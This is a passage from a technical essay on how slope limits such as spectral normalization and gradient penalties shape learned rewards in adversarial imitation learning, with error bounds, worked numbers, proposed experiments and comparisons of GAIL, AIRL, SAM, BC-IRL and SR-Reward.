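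The discriminator had learned to reward staying close to the ball, which is part of good play, since its logit fell steadily as the peg moved away. But its input covered only one moment at a time, so it had no information about how a movement developed. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests giving it a history of observations. The experiment did not compare regularizers, so it does not show whether spectral normalization would have helped. But it shows that keeping the discriminator from easily telling the agent from the expert is not enough if the discriminator then rewards only a small part of what the expert does.

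### An experiment that could settle the question

A useful experiment would start with Ant, where the two older studies disagree, and Humanoid, where regularization matters more. It would compare an unregularized discriminator with spectral normalization and with a one-sided gradient penalty on the logit. Both regularizers would use the same four slope limits, such as 1, 3, 10 and 30, which makes nine conditions. Each condition would need a range of discriminator learning rates, with and without input scaling, and both SAM and an imitator based on SAC. With six learning rates and 10 seeds, this comes to

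$$9 \times 6 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 10 = 4{,}320$$

agents, less than 1% of the number in the 2021 study.

The experimenters would also have to record the slopes of the logit and the reward at the state-action pairs the agent visits. If the unregularized agents succeed only when those slopes stay small, Blondé and colleagues are right that smoothness matters, even though an explicit constraint is unnecessary. If spectral normalization matches the gradient penalty once $K$ is larger, it failed with SAM because $K$ was too small. If the penalty still wins when the measured slopes are equal, the slope alone cannot explain its advantage.

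A correlation between slope and return would still leave the cause uncertain, so a second test should change the slope directly. The experimenters could take a setup that works and add a fine ripple to the reward,

$$r'(x) = r(x) + 0.05\sin(1000\,u^{\top}x),$$

where $x$ is the state-action pair and $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1. The ripple changes the reward by at most 0.05, but its slope reaches 50. It leaves the discriminator's own training rule untouched. If agents learned just as well with it, a small Lipschitz constant could not be a necessary condition, and the height of the false peaks in the reward would be a better explanation for the failures than their steepness. If a ripple this small stopped SAM from learning, that would be much stronger evidence for the smoothness argument than any comparison of regularizers.

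The experiment also needs a fair rule for choosing settings. The experimenters could tune each method on some tasks and then test it with the same settings on others, including tasks with human demonstrations. This would measure how well a method works for someone who has demonstrations but no reward to tune against.

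## What a bounded slope guarantees on unvisited states

An imitation agent often leaves the region where its discriminator has data. Early in training it falls and flails, and a new policy trained on an old reward may start in a state that no demonstration covers. The discriminator's loss has no term for such states, but a slope limit restricts how much the network's output there can differ from its output at the nearest data. How useful this bound is depends on how far away those data are and whether later training can correct the reward.

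### The envelope around the data

Suppose that the learned reward $r$ has slope at most $K$ everywhere, and that $x_i$ is any training point. Then $r(x)$ can exceed $r(x_i)$ by at most $K$ times the distance between the two points. This is true for every training point, so the lowest of these ceilings applies:

$$r(x) \;\le\; \min_i \big[\, r(x_i) + K\lVert x - x_i\rVert \,\big].$$

The same reasoning gives a floor, the largest value of $r(x_i) - K\lVert x-x_i\rVert$ over the data points $x_i$. The ceiling and floor meet at the data and move apart with distance from it. Both have slope at most $K$, so either could be the learned reward, and $K$ and the data alone therefore give no tighter limits.

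For example, let the logit be the reward, and let a visited pair have a reward of −2. With $K=1$, an unvisited pair at distance 3 can earn at most 1. Three unnormalized layers with spectral norm 3 have a product of 27, which would permit a reward of $-2 + 27\times 3 = 79$. (A real network's slope is usually far below the product, so 79 is a limit and not a prediction.)

The ceiling rules out narrow false peaks. Let $M$ be the reward of the expert's pairs. An unvisited pair can have a reward above $M$ only if it is farther than $(M - r(x_i))/K$ from every data point $x_i$. For an agent pair with a reward of −0.5 and $M = 1.5$, this minimum distance is 2 when $K=1$ but only 0.004 when $K=500$, the slope of the unconstrained step in the one-dimensional example.

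Scaling down the whole reward does not enlarge this protected region. Blondé and colleagues propose an addition to SAM called PURPLE, which multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the state or action. If the factor is the same at every step, it lowers the slope and $M - r(x_i)$ in the same proportion, so the radius does not change. Spectral normalization enlarges the region only if the discriminator's slope falls by a larger proportion than its separation of expert from agent.

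A bounded slope still permits broad false peaks. In the one-dimensional example, the discriminator with $K=1$ had a logit of 1.5 at $x=3$, the edge of the expert's data. At $x=10$ the logit can be anything from −5.5 to 8.5, so GAIL's reward can be anything from 0.004 to 8.5, while the highest reward at any expert point is 1.7. A broad peak can do more harm than a narrow one because an agent that explores at random would rarely find a spike 0.01 wide, but a reward that rises steadily for seven units can lead it to the top.

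### How the error grows with distance

Now suppose that the task has a true reward $R$ with slope at most $L$, and that the learned reward is within $\varepsilon$ of it at every data point. If $x$ is at distance $d$ from the nearest data point $x_i$, then

$$|r(x)-R(x)| \le |r(x)-r(x_i)| + |r(x_i)-R(x_i)| + |R(x_i)-R(x)| \le \varepsilon + (K+L)\,d .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $K = L = 1$, the error is at most 1.1 at distance 0.5 and 6.1 at distance 3. Raising $K$ to 27 raises the bound at distance 3 to 84.1.

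Reducing $K$ can also make $\varepsilon$ larger. Suppose $L=3$, and two data points 2 units apart have true rewards that differ by 6. With $K=1$, their learned rewards can differ by at most 2, so the learned reward must be wrong by at least 2 at one of them.

In adversarial imitation, $\varepsilon$ is also hard to interpret. When imitation succeeds, GAIL's reward flattens to a constant on the data, regardless of the task's true reward. AIRL aims to learn a more meaningful reward, but we can't measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true reward. The formula therefore describes how errors could spread from the data, but we can't use it to certify a particular trained network.

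Over a trajectory the errors add up. If the agent is at distance $d_t$ from the nearest data at step $t$, the learned and true totals differ by at most

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big[\varepsilon + (K+L)\,d_t\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the values above, an agent that always stays 0.5 away from the data can accumulate an error of up to 110. An agent that keeps drifting away can accumulate more. If its distance grows by 0.01 per step, the limit on the undiscounted error is 109 after 100 steps and 418 after 200, because the distance term grows with the square of the episode's length, as the total error of behavioral cloning can. Such drift is realistic because an agent that strays from the demonstrations is likely to keep straying until the episode resets, as Blondé and colleagues note.

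These sums also limit how much true reward a policy can lose by maximizing the learned reward instead. If the policy collects at least as much learned reward as the expert, its true reward falls short of the expert's by at most the total error along the expert's trajectories plus the total error along its own. The expert's total is usually small because the expert stays close to its demonstrations, but the policy's can be large because maximizing the learned reward favours trajectories where that reward is too high.

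Blondé and colleagues discuss earlier work that estimates a policy's return from a fixed dataset under smoothness assumptions. Its error bounds depend on distance in a similar way, growing as the data become more dispersed.

The distance $d$ includes the action as well as the state, so an erratic policy can move far from the data even in a familiar state. Limiting the policy's slope reduces this risk. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies spectral normalization to a humanoid robot's policy network and sets the limit with a coefficient in the last layer. The gradients measured during training stayed within the intended limit. If such a policy takes a sensible action in one state, it takes a similar one in neighbouring states, though the environment's dynamics can still move it away from the data.

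### True rewards with cliffs

Some true rewards change abruptly. A robot walking along a ledge might earn 1 per step on the ledge and −100 for a step over the edge. $L$ is then infinite, and the error formula gives no information however small $K$ is. A learned reward with $K=1$ also cannot reproduce this drop, since it can change by at most 0.01 between two points 0.01 apart.

This matters less when the bad event has lasting consequences. A robot that steps off the ledge lands on the ground below, in states far from any demonstration of walking. A smooth reward can be much lower there, so the Q-function can be steep at the edge even though the reward is not. But a robot arm that strikes a person may soon return to the states it was in before. The learned reward would then have to drop sharply at the moment of the collision, which a small $K$ may prevent.

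Sudden changes in reward are also hard for a value network such as the Q-network to represent. For this reason, Hafner and Riedmiller, whom Blondé and colleagues cite, advise using smooth rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. An engineer who smooths a known reward can choose which details to lose, but a slope limit on a learned reward applies to every detail.

### The limit does not control level or direction

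Spectral normalization does not constrain a network's biases, so the network can give high rewards to the whole input space without any steep slope. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a related danger in GAIL, where an overconfident discriminator can give poor transitions scores near 1 early in training, which makes the reward $-\log(1-D)$ very large. It also describes a remedy called CREDO, which clips these outlier rewards.

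Spectral normalization limits how quickly the reward can change between inputs, but not how high it can get. For example, raising $D$ from 0.9 to 0.999 triples GAIL's reward, from 2.3 to 6.9. This requires the logit to rise by 4.7, so with $K=1$ the two state-action pairs must be at least 4.7 units apart. Beyond that distance, the bound allows the higher reward. Clipping caps the reward everywhere but doesn't limit the slope below the cap. With both, the reward at $x$ is at most the smaller of the cap and $r(x_i)+K\lVert x-x_i\rVert$. If the cap equals the expert's usual reward, an unvisited state can receive at most that reward.

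*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) limits both the level and the slope of the reward without clipping. The reward is $e^{-h}$, where $h \ge 0$ measures the mismatch between the outputs of a trained network and a frozen random one. Training makes $h$ small on expert data and large on agent data. The slope of $h$ is at most the slope of the function that compares the two outputs, multiplied by the sum of the two networks' slopes. So if each network has slope at most 1, a comparison function with slope at most one half keeps the slope of $h$ at or below 1.

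The reward then always lies between 0 and 1. An agent pair with $h=3$ has a reward of 0.05. A pair one unit away has $h \ge 2$, so its reward is at most 0.14, but a pair three units away could have $h=0$ and the maximum reward of 1. An agent that receives the maximum reward in an unvisited state has no incentive to return to the expert's behaviour.

A slope limit also doesn't determine whether the reward rises or falls with distance from the data, and only a falling reward would lead a stray agent back. The limit even prevents the reward from falling quickly. If an expert pair has a logit of 1.5 and $K=1$, a pair half a unit away has a logit of at least 1, so the discriminator must assign at least a 73% probability that it came from the expert.

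This conflicts with methods that deliberately penalize unfamiliar states. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, add noise to expert pairs and train their reward to be lower on the noisy copies. The reward shrinks by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-\hat{s}\rVert}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the noisy copy of state $s$ and $\sigma$ sets how fast the reward decays. With $\sigma=0.1$, a displacement of 0.05 would reduce a reward of 1 to less than 0.01. That requires an average slope of about 20, so a reward with $K=1$ could not fall that fast.

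A reward that falls more slowly helps during exploration, because it still indicates which way leads back when the agent is half a unit off course. A reward that has already dropped to nearly zero there gives almost no guidance.

### Distance in 376 dimensions

Observations of the simulated humanoid have 376 coordinates, so two independent standardized observations are about 27 apart. With $K=1$, their logits could differ by as much as 27, which is enough to move $D$ from about 0.000001 to about 0.999999. A limit of 1 would therefore hardly restrict the reward at a typical unvisited state.

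More data would barely bring the nearest observation closer to a new one. With 500 independent observations, the nearest would be about 25 away, and with a million it would still be about 23 away.

Real bodies have joints that move together, which brings new states closer to the data. If the humanoid's observations varied along only five independent directions, with the same total variance, the nearest of 500 data points would be roughly 7 away. But this applies only to new states that follow the same patterns as the data. A humanoid lying on its side with its limbs in unusual positions does not follow them, and constraining the reward matters most in such states.

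The distance also depends on how the designer scales the inputs. Suppose only the torso's tilt matters for staying upright. Two states that differ only in tilt, by one standard deviation, are 1 unit apart, so their logits can differ by at most 1. Two states with the same tilt but unrelated values everywhere else are about 27 units apart, so their logits can differ by up to about 27. The limit is then tightest on the one difference that matters. Multiplying the tilt by 10 before it enters the network would relax the limit for tilt alone, but the designer would have to know in advance that tilt matters.

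### One limit for the whole space

A small $K$ can force the rewards of nearby states to be similar even when the states differ in important ways. With $K=1$, two points 0.1 apart have logits that differ by at most 0.1. If one has $D=0.5$, the other can have at most $D=0.525$, so GAIL's reward rises from 0.69 to at most 0.74. In a robot hand, 0.1 might separate a firm grip on a pen from one that lets it slip. The states will often be further apart once the pen has fallen, but the reward at the moment of the grip barely distinguishes the two grips.

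With $K=10$ the two logits can differ by 1, but the ceiling from the first example also rises. A pair 3 units from a visited pair with reward −2 could have a reward as high as 28 instead of 1. Spectral normalization applies the same bound everywhere, so it cannot allow a steep slope among the data and enforce a shallow one elsewhere.

Blondé and colleagues tested an extreme case of too tight a limit. They used a gradient penalty with a target slope of 0, which encourages a flat discriminator. The agent performed poorly unless the penalty's weight was so small that it had little effect on the discriminator.

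### Choosing where to limit the slope

A gradient penalty acts only at the points the algorithm samples, so a designer can concentrate it in one region. Blondé and colleagues compared three ways of choosing these points in off-policy imitation, all with a target slope of 1 and a penalty weight of 10.

| Scheme | Points where the penalty acts | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, as in the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | On lines between agent pairs and expert pairs | The lines get shorter as the agent approaches the expert |
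| DRAGAN | Around expert pairs, with added noise | None |
| NAGARD | Around agent pairs, with added noise | The region moves with the agent but keeps its size |

All three penalties did much better than no penalty in almost every environment. Applying the penalty along the segments gave the best returns on the four locomotion tasks and the steadiest training. DRAGAN and NAGARD did about equally well, although DRAGAN samples around the expert and NAGARD around the agent. Both became unstable late in training on some tasks, and DRAGAN's instability was clearest on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

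Blondé and colleagues attribute the result to applying the penalty along segments between the agent and the expert. The reward has to rise gradually along each segment, so each small improvement raises the agent's reward slightly. As the agent improves, the segments shrink and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap, while the other two schemes keep spreading their samples over the same large area.

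That area was very large, because the noise had a variance of 10 in every coordinate (a standard deviation of about 3.2), while observations in these tasks usually range from −5 to 5. The noise would typically move a point by about 12 units on Hopper, with 14 inputs, and by about 34 on Ant, with 119. DRAGAN and NAGARD therefore put most of their samples far from the data, so their results provide little evidence about penalties that act close to a demonstration. A noise level of 0.1 would test such penalties more fairly.

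Spectral normalization also limits the slope in distant regions, but its limit holds everywhere at once. A penalty has a limited number of samples, so using some far away leaves fewer between the agent and the expert. DRAGAN and NAGARD were the two variants that often failed to keep the discriminator's slope below the target along the agent's path. The comparison suggests that the benefit in online imitation comes mainly from the region between agent and expert, not that limiting the slope far away does harm. The wider coverage of spectral normalization may therefore add little to returns.

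Spectral normalization with a loose limit, such as $K=10$, could rule out extreme slopes everywhere, while an added penalty on the segments could keep the slope lower along the agent's route. The reward's level and direction far from the data would still be undetermined.

### False peaks that the agent visits

In online adversarial imitation, visiting a false peak usually starts to remove it. Suppose the discriminator gives $x=10$ a logit of 8.5 and the agent goes there. The discriminator then trains on the new pairs as negative examples. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit on agent pairs equals $D$, which is initially 0.9998 at $x=10$, so the gradient pushing the logit down starts close to its maximum of 1. With $K=1$, the logit can fall as far as −5.5 without lowering the value at the expert's point $x=3$.

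Blondé and colleagues describe a similar process for the gradient penalty. An exploring agent may choose an action outside the region where the penalty has limited the slope, and later discriminator updates may then extend the limit to that action.

A slope limit makes mistakes close to the demonstrations slower and harder to correct than peaks far from them. If a bad state is 0.1 from an expert state and the slope limit $K$ is 1, the discriminator cannot lower the bad state's logit more than 0.1 below the expert state's. To lower it further, the discriminator must also lower the expert state's logit, which worsens its fit to the demonstrations.

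Replay also delays the correction. If the agent adds 1,000 pairs from a false peak to a buffer of a million, a random batch of 256 includes one of them only about once every four updates. But the buffer keeps those pairs as negative examples after the agent stops visiting the peak. GAIL discards its old data, so it then has no training examples there to keep the reward low, and the peak may return.

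*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses stored negatives in a different setting, where a language model learns to reason from demonstrations. Its discriminator trains on positive and negative examples from earlier iterations and takes several steps for each policy update to keep up with the policy. The method also clips each token's reward between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, which limits how much the model can gain from an error before the discriminator corrects it.

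Correction works only if the discriminator remains informative afterwards. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that the discriminator in AMP, an adversarial method for imitating recorded motion, is unstable and not smooth. When a discriminator separates expert from agent perfectly, the false peaks disappear, but the agent can receive nearly the same low reward for everything it does, as on the plateau in the one-dimensional example.

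### Rewards that no longer change

A frozen reward does not get these corrections. The risk is greatest when a new agent explores freely while maximizing an old reward, as when Fu and colleagues trained a disabled ant on AIRL's reward. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, tested this kind of reuse with changed starting positions and goals.

The first experiment used a point that had to move to the centre of a plane in five steps, with four demonstrations. AIRL's reward was high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. New policies that started between the paths got little guidance, and after 5 million training steps their final squared distance to the goal averaged 0.53. This average is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.78 over three seeds. After 15 million steps the distance fell to 0.08, because the agents eventually found the paths by exploring.

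In this case the reward failed because it was flat, not because it had a false peak. A flat reward satisfies every slope limit, so spectral normalization would not rule this failure out. It might make the reward fall more gradually around each path, which could guide agents from further away, but it does not ensure that the reward reflects the distance to the goal.

BC-IRL instead updates a policy on the current reward, measures how well that policy's actions match the demonstrations, and follows the gradient back through the policy update to improve the reward. On the plane, this produced a reward that rose towards the goal from every direction, and new policies ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from the goal.

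The difference was clearer on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in space. Both methods learned from 100 demonstrations with goals in a cube 0.2 metres wide. New policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time when the goals came from a 0.25-metre cube, but only 34% of the time with a 0.55-metre cube. The rates for BC-IRL were 100% and 76%. AIRL's reward therefore worked well close to the demonstrations and much less well farther away, which the error formula permits but does not require.

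Offline imitation learns from a fixed dataset without new interaction, so false peaks in the reward cannot become negative examples. They also do less direct harm than in free exploration, because a standard Q-function update uses the reward only at stored state-action pairs, and a false reward elsewhere never enters the target. A false reward becomes dangerous if a planner or a learned model of the environment generates new states and the reward network is used to score them. The Q-network can also overestimate actions that are missing from the dataset, and limiting the reward's slope does not prevent this.

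Azad and colleagues designed SR-Reward for the offline setting. Without using agent data, they train a network to predict how often the expert will encounter each feature of the state and action in the future, discounting later encounters. The reward is the length of the predicted vector. Without a correction, the network gave high rewards to state-action pairs that the expert never visited.

Training on noisy copies of the demonstrations reduced this overestimation. In a task where a robot hand moves an object, Azad and colleagues corrupted expert trajectories with increasing noise and added up the learned rewards. The totals fell only modestly, even under heavy noise, when training didn't include the noisy copies, but when it did, they dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and fell steeply as noise increased. The copies lie close to the demonstrations, however, and Azad and colleagues warn that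 rewards further away can still be too high. They consider the method better suited to offline learning, where the agent explores little, than to online learning with the same reward.

Other work supplies examples of non-expert behaviour. *Noise-Guided Transport* criticizes random expert distillation for learning its reward offline from expert data alone, and uses the agent's own behaviour as negative examples. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds a second set of demonstrations, of unknown quality, in its offline phase. It clusters the states in each dataset, estimates the ratio of how common each kind of state is in the expert and supplementary data, and trains the discriminator towards that ratio. A broader dataset also reduces the distance $d$ to the nearest data, which tightens the envelope without lowering $K$. But the estimated ratio gives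 no target for states in neither dataset.

None of these offline studies isolates the effect of spectral normalization on unvisited states. That would require training reward networks that differ only in $K$, freezing them, and comparing them with the true reward at increasing distances from the data. It would also require training new policies on each frozen reward, because a reward with a small average error can still have one false peak that a policy learns to exploit.

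The corruption test of Azad and colleagues could provide part of such an experiment, but a high score on it would not always favour spectral normalization. In a task with 50 inputs, noise of 0.1 per input typically moves a pair by about 0.7, so with $K=1$ its reward can fall by at most about 0.7. A reward trained on noisy copies of the demonstrations could fall much further, which would separate the corrupted trajectory more clearly from the original. The slope limit would still apply further from the demonstrations, where the noisy copies no longer help.
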